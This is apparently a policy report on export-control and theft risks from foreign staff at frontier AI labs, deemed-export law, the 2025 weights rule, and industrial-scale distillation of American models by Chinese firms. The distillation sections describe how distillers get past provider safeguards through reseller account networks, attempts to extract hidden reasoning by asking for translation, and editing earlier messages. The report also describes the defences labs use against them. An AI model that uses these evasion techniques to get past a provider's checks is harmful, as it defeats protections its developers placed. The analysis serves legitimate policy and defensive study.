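# Foreign employees at frontier AI labs: the security and export-control risks of access to unreleased weights, code and evaluations

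## Who can reach what inside an AI lab, and what counts as an export

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. They recruit worldwide, and some of their foreign staff work with material that outsiders never see, including unreleased models, the code behind them, tests for dangerous abilities, and the files that hold the finished models.

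Giving foreign employees access to unreleased weights, code and evaluations raises two problems. An employee could steal something, for money, for a rival or for a foreign government. The company itself could also break export law, because the United States treats showing certain technical information to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article on the national-security law site Just Security, points out that defence contractors, chipmakers, aerospace firms and universities have worked under this rule for decades. AI adds a new complication because a model can generate sensitive information on demand, including information that no employee ever wrote down.

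### What an employee can reach

The baseline is access to the released product, which an employee can use on the same terms as any customer. The user types a request and the model answers, subject to filters, terms of use and account checks. The model stays on the company's servers, and the company can log requests, change the filters or close the account.

Querying an unreleased model works the same way as querying a released one. Internal models are typically more capable and less constrained than the public version, according to Just Security, so someone with access may get answers that the released product would refuse to give or could not produce. The company can cut off an employee's access at any time, but the employee keeps any answers already copied.

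Evaluation workflows are the prompts, tools, scoring guides, logs and results a lab uses to test what a model can do. Anyone who has them can see where a model is dangerous and how the lab found out. The logs of a weapons-related test may well be more sensitive than the model's ordinary output, because an expert has already chosen the questions and graded which answers would help an attacker.

A competitor with its own chips and data can use source code and research notes to repeat the work, even though they do not contain the model. The notes also record what failed, which can save the competitor months of expensive experiments. Employees who change jobs take much of this knowledge with them, even if they take no files.

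Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run and alter the model without the developer's filters or account checks, and the developer cannot monitor or stop them. Some labs, such as Google, also design their own processors. Someone with those designs and access to a chip factory can copy or adapt the hardware.

Different jobs need different parts of this.

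| Role | What the work usually requires | Where the main exposure lies |
|---|---|---|
| Product engineer | The released product, its application code, sometimes an early look at the next model | Query access before a launch |
| Pretraining researcher | Training code, research notes, results of experiments, unreleased models | Methods that a person can carry away in memory |
| Infrastructure engineer | The computing clusters and storage systems that hold training runs and weights | The weights file, through administrator rights |
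| Evaluator | Unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off, and the evaluation workflow | Hazardous answers and the records of them |
| Security staff | Access logs, permission systems, encryption keys | The power to grant access or to hide its misuse |
| Chip designer | Processor designs, design software, manufacturing data | Hardware designs, a field export law covers in detail |

Job titles are only a rough guide to who can reach what. A junior infrastructure engineer may have access rights to a weights file that a prominent researcher lacks, because the engineer maintains the storage and the researcher only needs the results. An article in Just Security predicts that most employees will never need controlled information, and that only a few could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards.

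### Theft and unlicensed release

Theft happens when someone decides to copy files or to give an outsider what the company provided for work, which export lawyers call diversion. Theft does not depend on citizenship, and an American engineer with administrator rights can take the weights as easily as a foreign one.

An unlicensed release can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose a manager gives a new hire access to a repository of controlled source code, and nobody has checked whether sharing the code with someone of the new hire's nationality requires a licence. If one was required, the company makes an unlicensed export when the new hire reads the code, even if the new hire is loyal and never shows it to anyone. A company that follows every export rule can still have its weights stolen by someone who was legally allowed to see them.

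Civil fines can reach roughly $374,000 or more per violation under the Commerce Department's rules and over $1.2 million under the State Department's, according to the law firm Buchalter's *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (2026). Prison terms of up to 20 years are reserved for wilful violations.

Deemed-export rules cover even honest colleagues because, the government argues, people learn technology by working with those who know it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the responsible agency, defends its reviews in its *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, by arguing that nothing passes on design knowledge better than working "side-by-side" with colleagues in a lab or factory. That argument fits an AI lab well, but it also shows the limits of the rule, which governs the moment of disclosure and can do little about what a former employee remembers.

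### The deemed-export rule, step by step

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Under *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, a company makes a deemed export when it releases "technology" or source code to a foreign person who is in the country. Releasing object code does not count. To determine whether an employee's access needs a licence, a compliance officer has to answer five questions.

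The officer first asks whether the law controls the item. The EAR cover almost everything in the United States except published information, patents, the results of fundamental research and items that another agency exclusively controls. Fundamental research means work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The EAR therefore cover a lab's unpublished improvement to a method, even if the method itself is exempt because it appeared in a conference paper. An item that the EAR cover may still not need a licence. Licence requirements apply mainly to items on the Commerce Control List, and BIS labels covered items that are not on the list "EAR99".

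Whether access counts as a deemed export also depends on the form of the item. "Technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Source code is a program as engineers write and read it, and object code is the compiled version that a machine executes. An employee who only runs object code has not received a deemed export by doing so. Weights do not fit neatly into these categories. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "model weights" only by referring to entry 4E091 on the control list, so the definition alone cannot settle the status of a weights file. Model output is even harder to classify. Just Security argues that a frontier model's answer can be controlled technology, depending on the case, even where the law does not control the model. If that is right, an evaluator could receive controlled information without opening a controlled file.

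Under Bureau of Industry and Security rules, a release takes place when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange such information orally or in writing. This can happen without anyone handing over a copy or taking anything out of the building. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's own researchers, gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples. In an AI lab, a code review on a shared screen or a conversation at a whiteboard would be enough.

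Anyone who shares a password or key with "knowledge" that this will lead to an unauthorised release needs the same permission as for the release itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and investigators may infer it from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. Access to properly encrypted technology or software does not count as a release if the encryption is end-to-end, meets federal standards or their equivalent, and satisfies a few further conditions. An infrastructure engineer who moves encrypted files without holding the keys therefore seems to fall outside the rule, but a colleague who administers the keys may be covered.

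The officer then asks whether the recipient is a foreign person. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies that term to anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual under immigration law, such as a refugee or a person granted asylum. "Foreign person" and "foreign national" are synonyms in the EAR, which can cause confusion because "foreign national" ordinarily means anyone without US citizenship, including green-card holders. The ordinary meaning is still useful for describing permanent residents, who are foreign nationals but are not covered by the deemed-export rule.

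A Chinese citizen who holds a green card is not a foreign person for export purposes. If she works on a chip-design team and her manager shows her controlled source code in the California office, no export takes place, so no licence is needed.

Her colleague has the same passport, training and job, but he works on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled employees, so he is a foreign person. If the manager shows him the same code, that counts as exporting it to China, and the company needs a licence beforehand if sending the code to China would require one.

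The difference between the two engineers does not depend on their conduct or loyalties, and a green card can end it overnight. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) explain that when a licensed employee receives a green card, the law no longer requires the licence, so the company reports the change and BIS ends the yearly reporting. How soon an employee gets a green card depends partly on the queue. *Voices of Innovation*, a 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that in one common category of employment-based green card, Chinese applicants waited about four years, while Indian applicants whose cases came up in November 2022 had waited at least 11.

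For a foreign person, the officer must also establish which country counts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency", not their place of birth, although summaries often refer to nationality. According to an archived BIS answer, an exporter treats a Chinese citizen who has since become a Canadian citizen as Canadian. An Indian citizen with permanent residency in the United Kingdom counts as British for as long as the residency lasts, even while working in the United States. The test can also work against an employee, such as a citizen of a close American ally who has since become a permanent resident of a country under tighter controls. Where a person's status is unclear, for example because of signs of involvement with missile or nuclear programmes, BIS can look at their family, professional, financial and employment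 ties.

A company needs a licence to release an item to a foreign person if exporting that item to the person's country would require one, unless an exception applies. A British employee may therefore be free to see code that a Chinese employee cannot see until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves. BIS does not regulate the hiring itself. A company may employ someone who used to work for an organisation on the Entity List, a list of parties that face extra licence requirements, and the usual test then applies. The rule is stricter for a visitor who is still on that organisation's payroll. In BIS's example of an Indian employee on sabbatical, the host firm needs a licence even for technology that could otherwise go to India without one, because the release counts as a transfer to the employer.

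The government can also impose a requirement on one company by letter, as it did in June 2026 with an order that cut foreign-person employees off from two Anthropic models. Labs usually have to consider export licences much earlier, when they prepare visa paperwork. An employer filing an H-1B petition must state either that the worker's access needs no export licence or that it will obtain one before granting access, as Buchalter notes. To answer carefully, a lab must know which of its code and information the control list covers.

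### Where the State Department's rules differ

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons, related services and the associated "technical data". Anything that falls exclusively under the ITAR is outside the EAR. The two regimes define foreign persons in nearly the same way. Like the EAR's definition, the ITAR's (eCFR, *§ 120.63 Foreign person*) excludes permanent residents and protected individuals.

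The EAR and the ITAR differ on which country counts. The ITAR text, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, treats a release to a foreign person in the United States as an export to every country where that person holds or has ever held citizenship or now has permanent residency. An engineer who gave up a Chinese passport for a Canadian one is Canadian under the EAR, but under the ITAR a release to that engineer is an export to both Canada and China.

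Most work at an AI lab has little to do with weapons data, so the EAR will usually apply. Evaluators are the most likely exception. A test that tries to draw weapons-related answers from a model could yield technical data, and a lab cannot always tell beforehand which regime an answer will fall under, as Just Security observes. This uncertainty is a serious problem for Chinese nationals, because the State Department's policy is to deny licences to share technical data with them, whereas BIS will at least consider an application.

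### How many employees this concerns

There is no official count of foreign employees at frontier AI labs. Just Security notes that company-level workforce figures are not public, and the labs do not publish breakdowns by citizenship or immigration status. The available numbers come from research papers and, more recently, visa filings.

About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to the most familiar estimate, from the July 2023 CSET study. The study ranked US-based authors by number of AI papers, by citations and by a combined measure of the two. The top 100 on each list came to 217 different people, of whom at least 152 were born abroad or attended high school or university there. China was the most common origin, with 50 researchers, followed by India with 14.

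The figure may not describe today's labs accurately, because the papers appeared between 2010 and 2021, about 74 percent of the researchers worked mainly at universities in those years, and most were in the later stages of their careers or had retired. The category is also far wider than "foreign person". It could include an American with a foreign doctorate or someone who became a US citizen decades ago, and CSET makes no claim about anyone's legal status. The study shows how heavily American AI research has depended on people from elsewhere, but it cannot show what share of a lab's staff the deemed-export rule covers.

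*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), by the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, used a younger sample of researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. Researchers of American and Chinese origin together made up 75 percent of this group at US institutions in 2022, up from 58 percent in 2019. The Chinese share alone rose from 27 to 38 percent, slightly overtaking the American share of 37 percent, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*.

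"Origin" in these data means the country of a researcher's first degree. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* notes that this may undercount researchers from China, since a student who grew up in Nanjing and took a first degree at Berkeley is counted as American. The measure is even less precise for export law, because it doesn't show a researcher's current citizenship or whether they hold a green card.

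Many of these people stay long enough for their status to change. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), by two Carnegie Endowment researchers, traced the 100 Chinese-origin authors in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had been at US institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, including 41 at companies. Ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, now among China's leading model developers. Moving home is lawful, and the study offers no evidence that any of the ten took anything with them.

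There is less evidence on the labs themselves. When Meta's chief executive presented the company's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining. All were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), a New York Times report published in The Star. These were hand-picked senior hires, and "immigrant" again does not specify their legal status.

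Visa filings are a closer measure of the legal category, since an H-1B worker is normally a foreign person. Between the second quarter of fiscal 2025 and the same quarter of fiscal 2026, certified H-1B applications rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic, from 20 to 63 at OpenAI, and from 641 to 765 at the chip designer Nvidia, according to federal labour data in Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (2026). They rose despite a $100,000 fee that the Trump administration imposed on many new petitions in September 2025 (Munis, 2026, *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn’t flinch at Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee*).

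These figures count applications in a single quarter. Nvidia's total, for example, includes promotions and transfers as well as new hires. The figures exclude employees on other visas, such as the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability, and don't distinguish hires who will work on a billing page from those who will work on the cluster that stores the weights.

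## What outsiders can take through the released product: distillation of American models

The risk added by an employee's access depends on what a rival could already get with a customer account. A rival can question the released product millions of times and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. American labs and US security agencies say that Chinese companies have done this on an industrial scale. The campaigns they describe used customer accounts and did not need anyone inside the labs.

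### How distillation works

Distillation needs a strong "teacher" model and a weaker "student". Developers write questions in the area they care about, such as fixing software bugs, and send them to the teacher. They throw out the bad answers and train the student on the rest until it answers similar questions much as the teacher does.

Distillation can use a small amount of data. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a second OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams short of computing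 power because they pay for a difficult answer once and can keep training on it.

A teacher model can provide grades and reasoning as well as answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, one of China's best-known labs, had the company's model Claude grade answers against a scoring guide. Such grades can steer reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, so that the student model could learn the method.

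Labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic acknowledges. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune in June that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. The June order against Anthropic raised the separate question of whether customer access can itself be an export.

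### What the student learns

A student model learns the teacher model's behaviour on the topics the student's developers ask about. A campaign aimed at coding improves the student's coding much more than its chemistry. According to Anthropic, MiniMax, another Chinese lab, concentrated on coding and the use of software tools, while Moonshot AI also targeted data analysis and computer vision.

The student's developers don't get the teacher's weights or find out which data the American lab used, how it ran the training or which experiments failed. They still need a capable model to start from and enough chips to train it. Distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, according to AsiaOne, though it can preserve selected skills in a system that costs less to run.

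The reasoning a model writes before it answers is the most valuable thing a customer can extract. Anthropic measured its value to a student model using SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许 (2026) reported for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that a student trained on full reasoning records from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. Withholding the full reasoning therefore lowered the score by almost nine points, but the student trained on summaries still achieved a respectable score. The comparison does not show how much of either score came from distillation, because it does not include the student's score before training.

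Filters limit what a student model can learn, since a refusal contains no answer to copy, but they do not carry over to the student. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, and its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese lab Zhipu, also called Z.AI, of distilling the hacking-related abilities of leading American models. A filter can block an openly malicious request, but it has to let through ordinary programming questions, whose answers teach many of the skills used in hacking.

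A distiller also has to wait for a model to be released. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, but it could not have started while the model was still internal.

### The labs' own counts

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said distillers had targeted them. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Anthropic has published the most figures and has named the companies it holds responsible.

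| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Anthropic's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not specified | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Not specified | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not specified | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | April to June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | September 2026 |
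| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | September 2026 |

The June figure comes from a letter to US senators, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The September figures come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the totals can't be added together.

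The February campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging fewer than 700 exchanges each. At that level, a single account may look like a normal business customer. Alibaba's traffic later peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That is roughly 850 exchanges per account in one day.

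Anthropic made all of these attributions. The company says it relied on IP addresses, request metadata and other technical traces, and that some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check most of this. The number of exchanges is also a crude measure, since an exchange may be a one-line reply or a long piece of code, and the total does not show how much a student model improved.

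### The September 2026 advisory and the Chinese reply

In an April memo, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

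Their strongest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the inference is weak, because a company can collect a hundred million answers and still make most of its progress through its own engineers' work.

Some details in the advisory also need explaining. It says DeepSeek used a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after the stated period and long after R1's first release. Later versions of the DeepSeek models might account for the mismatch. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone could use without an account because OpenAI gives away its weights. These oddities don't refute the broader accusation,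 which fits Anthropic's separate findings, but they are a reason to treat the model-by-model lists with care.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", EconoTimes reports. Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

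The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations, and Alibaba had not answered the state-run Global Times in June. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. Tian calls distillation a widely used way to compress models and says the allegations are meant to hold back China's progress. Distillation is widely used for this purpose, but that does not answer the charge of using fraudulent accounts.

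### How much of the narrowing gap distillation explains

An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, AsiaOne reports.

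Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security, although the United States controls about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 percent. Brookings has suggested that distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs stay so close with so much less computing power. Better algorithms could also explain it. Separating the two effects would require training a Chinese company's model with and without the American models' answers and comparing the results. The published counts of exchanges do not measure how much those answers improved the Chinese models.

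The evidence better supports the claim that distillation is an important factor in Chinese developers' progress than the claim that it is the main reason for it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the stronger claim, and people close to Chinese developers have an interest in the weaker one. Even the Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

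### The barriers a customer meets

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Distillers get around this through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace those that Anthropic bans. Anthropic says one network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. The security agencies also describe teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk.

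Providers look for patterns across accounts. A request for expert data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that companies share intelligence with each other, subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, and watch for new accounts that immediately hit maximum usage.

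Anthropic's newer defences concentrate on the reasoning records. Developers who use its programming interface could previously edit the earlier messages around a piece of reasoning, which has legitimate uses but is also a common distillation technique. Anthropic now blocks this for new accounts on several models and for all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Automated classifiers block attempts to extract the reasoning by other means, such as asking the model to translate it. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September they have had to pay for blocked requests. 许 reports that Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack.

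Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The reduction applies only to Claude, and the company warns that distillers can switch to models with weaker protection. Other providers may hesitate to adopt similar measures because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning them away.

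Few of these barriers work in the same way against an employee.

| Barrier | Effect on a customer | Position of an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Regional and account checks | Block or delay access | The company has already granted access |
| Usage limits | Slow down bulk collection | Research may require very large volumes |
| Filters | Refuse hazardous requests | Some evaluators work with safeguards off |
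| Protected reasoning | Hides the full working | Some researchers may need to read it |
| Bans | End access, often after some data has left | The company can end access, but copies remain |
| Logging | The provider records the requests | The employer can log too, but some security staff control the logs |

### Whether product access makes inside access matter less

Some argue that a rival has little reason to recruit an employee if it can copy a model's abilities from outside. This is largely right for the everyday behaviour of a released model. A company that can query the model through thousands of accounts gains little from an employee who can ask it the same questions, so restricting that employee would do almost nothing to protect the released model's answers.

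The argument fails for everything the product does not expose. A rival needs inside access to reach an unreleased model, which would give it a head start of weeks or months over competitors who must wait for the launch. It also needs inside access to get answers given with the safeguards off, including any controlled information they contain, and the lab's records of its hazardous tests. Training code and research notes show the method that a distiller has to work out alone. A rival that had the code and notes as well as the model's answers would be better off than with either alone, since the notes could help it make more of the answers it collects.

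Even for distillation, an insider may have an advantage. Labs that distil their own models need large sets of selected answers. A rival must collect such a set one exchange at a time while evading classifiers and bans, but an employee on the right team may be able to open the lab's finished set.

Stolen weights would remove the remaining obstacles to distillation, because whoever held them could distil from the model indefinitely and see its full reasoning. Better defences on the product may also make inside access more attractive. If distillers now get a tenth or a hundredth of the reasoning data they used to, a rival has more reason to look for someone inside the lab who can read all of it.

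## Weights, source code and chip designs in export law: the January 2025 weights rule

A copy of a model's weights would give a rival more than any distillation campaign could, but no American export rule mentioned weights by name until January 2025. That month, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) describes the rule's controls on model weights as the first such export controls. Most of the rule concerned worldwide sales of AI chips. The part on weights centred on a new entry in the Commerce Control List, 4E091. Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations.

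### What entry 4E091 covers

The entry covers the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) defines parameters as any values a model learns in training. Operations are the mathematical steps in the initial training and any later fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and select the training data.

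BIS included a worked example of the calculation. A simple network layer with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process one piece of training data, and another 4N to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training on D pieces therefore takes about 6ND operations. By this formula, a model with one trillion parameters would cross the threshold after roughly 17 trillion tokens of text.

The rule also covers models trained on data from other models. If more than a tenth of the training uses unpublished data from a single generating model, the developer must count the operations that produced the data towards the new model's training total. If the generating model's weights are unpublished too, the developer must add the operations that trained it. A small model that a lab distils from a large internal one may therefore also be on the control list. The provision would rarely apply to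 outsiders who distil a model, because they typically add a few thousand or a few million stolen answers to a much larger training run.

The Bureau of Industry and Security chose computing power as a stand-in for ability because performance tends to rise with it, but conceded that better measures might appear. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because companies already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world and foreign developers also offered such models. The threshold does not measure what a model can do, so a small model that specialises in biology or hacking falls below it however dangerous it is.

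BIS deliberately left source code and model architecture out of the entry. It reasoned that developers often publish their basic architectures and supporting code, and that outsiders can reverse-engineer the rest more easily than they can train new weights. An adversary with the code but not the weights cannot run the model, and cannot train a replacement without thousands of advanced chips. This argument is convincing when the adversary is a terrorist group, but much less so when it is a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, which have chips, train competitive models and could immediately use an American lab's code and research notes.

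### The exemption for openly published weights

Entry 4E091 does not apply to weights that a developer has published. It also exempts models built on published weights if the additional training uses no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the computing needed to match the best open model, whichever is higher.

A lab also needs no licence for closed weights if it trained them with less computing than it would take to match the most capable open model using the best published methods. This threshold rises as open models improve. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that nobody has a reason to steal a weaker model when a stronger one is free to download.

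BIS gave several reasons for exempting open models. It knew of none above the threshold in January 2025, and it judged the best of them less capable than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits to small companies and independent safety researchers outweighed the risks for the time being. The main objection to the exemption is that publication is irreversible. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

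Once a lab publishes a model's weights, restricting which employees can open the file achieves nothing, in law or in practice. The exemption does not cover unpublished versions of the model, its training code or the results of its safety tests, which the lab may still hold.

The exemption for weaker closed models is harder to defend on security grounds. It compares models' general ability, using "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". A closed model could score below the best open model overall and still be better at finding software vulnerabilities. An employee could then take valuable weights that the entry did not control.

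### What the rule said about employees

BIS placed weights in the "technology" part of the control list, which made them subject to the deemed-export rule. Without an exemption, a lab would have needed a licence before letting any foreign person open a listed weights file in its own offices.

The rule has a broad exemption. Under *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the licence requirements "do not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports for 'permanent regular employees'" of certain companies. (A deemed reexport is a similar release abroad, for example to an Indian engineer in a London office.) The company or its ultimate parent must be headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allied countries and territories, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. The exemption applies regardless of the employee's nationality, so a Chinese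 citizen on the permanent staff of OpenAI could open the complete weights of its best model without a licence under this control.

The regulation covers only these companies' permanent and regular employees. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanatory notes to the rule use the broader phrase "persons employed", which would include almost anyone on the payroll. Under a definition taken from another part of the bureau's rules, a permanent and regular employee is someone the company employs for at least a year. A contractor also qualifies if the relationship is long-term, the company directs the work, and the contractor works full time for that company alone and signs a non-disclosure certificate.

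This definition excludes some people who work inside AI labs, such as a doctoral student on a three-month internship or a consultant who tests models for two labs at once. If either is a Chinese citizen, the lab would need a licence to show them listed weights, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial. For citizens of the allied countries, it would apply a presumption of approval, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* also explains.

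The exemption lifts only the regional-stability requirement. Entry 4E091 also carries a separate anti-terrorism control for Iran, Syria and North Korea, so a lab would probably still need a licence to share controlled weights with an Iranian citizen on its permanent staff.

The exemption also does not cover an employee who carries the weights to another country on a laptop. This is an ordinary export, so the worldwide licence requirement applies. The rule gives American and allied companies a licence exception for sending weights to most countries outside China's group if the recipient has specified security measures in place.

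BIS wrote that a single diversion of weights could do extreme damage, because thieves can copy them endlessly and send them anywhere. Yet it demanded security measures from a British company that wanted to store the weights, while the employee exemption set no such condition for an American lab where hundreds of people could open them. The rule controlled where weights go and left the labs to manage the risk from insiders.

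### The decision not to enforce it

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told BIS not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries.

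BIS said it would formalise the rescission with a notice in the Federal Register and write a replacement, but did not say when the new rule would come or what it would contain (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, 2025). It issued three guidance documents the same day, on chips for training AI models, the diversion of advanced chips and China's own advanced chips (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). None set a new rule for weights.

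The eCFR text of 8 June 2026 still contained the licence requirement for weights and the exemption for permanent employees. The regulations also kept the licence exception that BIS wrote for the rule, eCFR's *§ 740.27 License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*. At the end of June, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the rule as one the administration had chosen not to enforce.

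A policy of non-enforcement is weaker protection than a repeal, because BIS can start enforcing the rule without writing a new one. This hardly matters for most of a lab's permanent staff, because the exemption would free them from the licence requirement even if BIS enforced it. But interns, short-term contractors and visiting researchers may be able to open a weights file today only because BIS is not enforcing the rule, and a cautious lab would still deny them access.

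The June 2026 order to Anthropic took the opposite approach to employees, but it applied only to that company. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could write a rule covering every developer by using 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list for new technologies that give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage.

A 0Y521 listing lasts one year. BIS can extend it for up to two more years if the government has proposed an international control, and beyond that only if the Under Secretary finds it in the national interest. The eCFR paragraph on 0Y521 contains no exemption for permanent employees. Unless BIS added one, a temporary listing of weights could restrict a lab's foreign staff more than the January 2025 rule would have.

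### Unpublished source code and training know-how

No entry on the control list covers the training of AI models as such. Training code, research notes and data recipes therefore require a licence only if the EAR cover them and something else in the regulations requires one.

Fundamental research stays outside the EAR as long as the researchers intend to publish it, so they can send a draft paper to a Chinese co-author without raising an export question. Once the company decides to keep the result to itself, the EAR cover the unpublished technology or software under Bureau of Industry and Security rules.

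This can happen to work that began as open science. Suppose a team finds a way to halve the computing a training run needs and starts writing it up for a conference, but its managers block the paper for commercial reasons. The method is now proprietary information under the EAR, even though the method itself hasn't changed. A lab that reserves the right to stop any paper on commercial grounds can't safely assume that its internal research was ever exempt.

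Not all technology covered by the EAR needs a licence. An ordinary training method is not on the control list, so it will usually be EAR99. A company can generally share EAR99 technology without a licence unless an embargoed country, a restricted party or a prohibited use is involved.

The team's managers could therefore show the secret method to a Chinese citizen in the California office without a licence. Under export law, they could usually send it to a company in Beijing as well. The prospect of losing a commercial advantage deters them from doing so. If an employee sent the method without permission, the lab would turn to trade-secret law.

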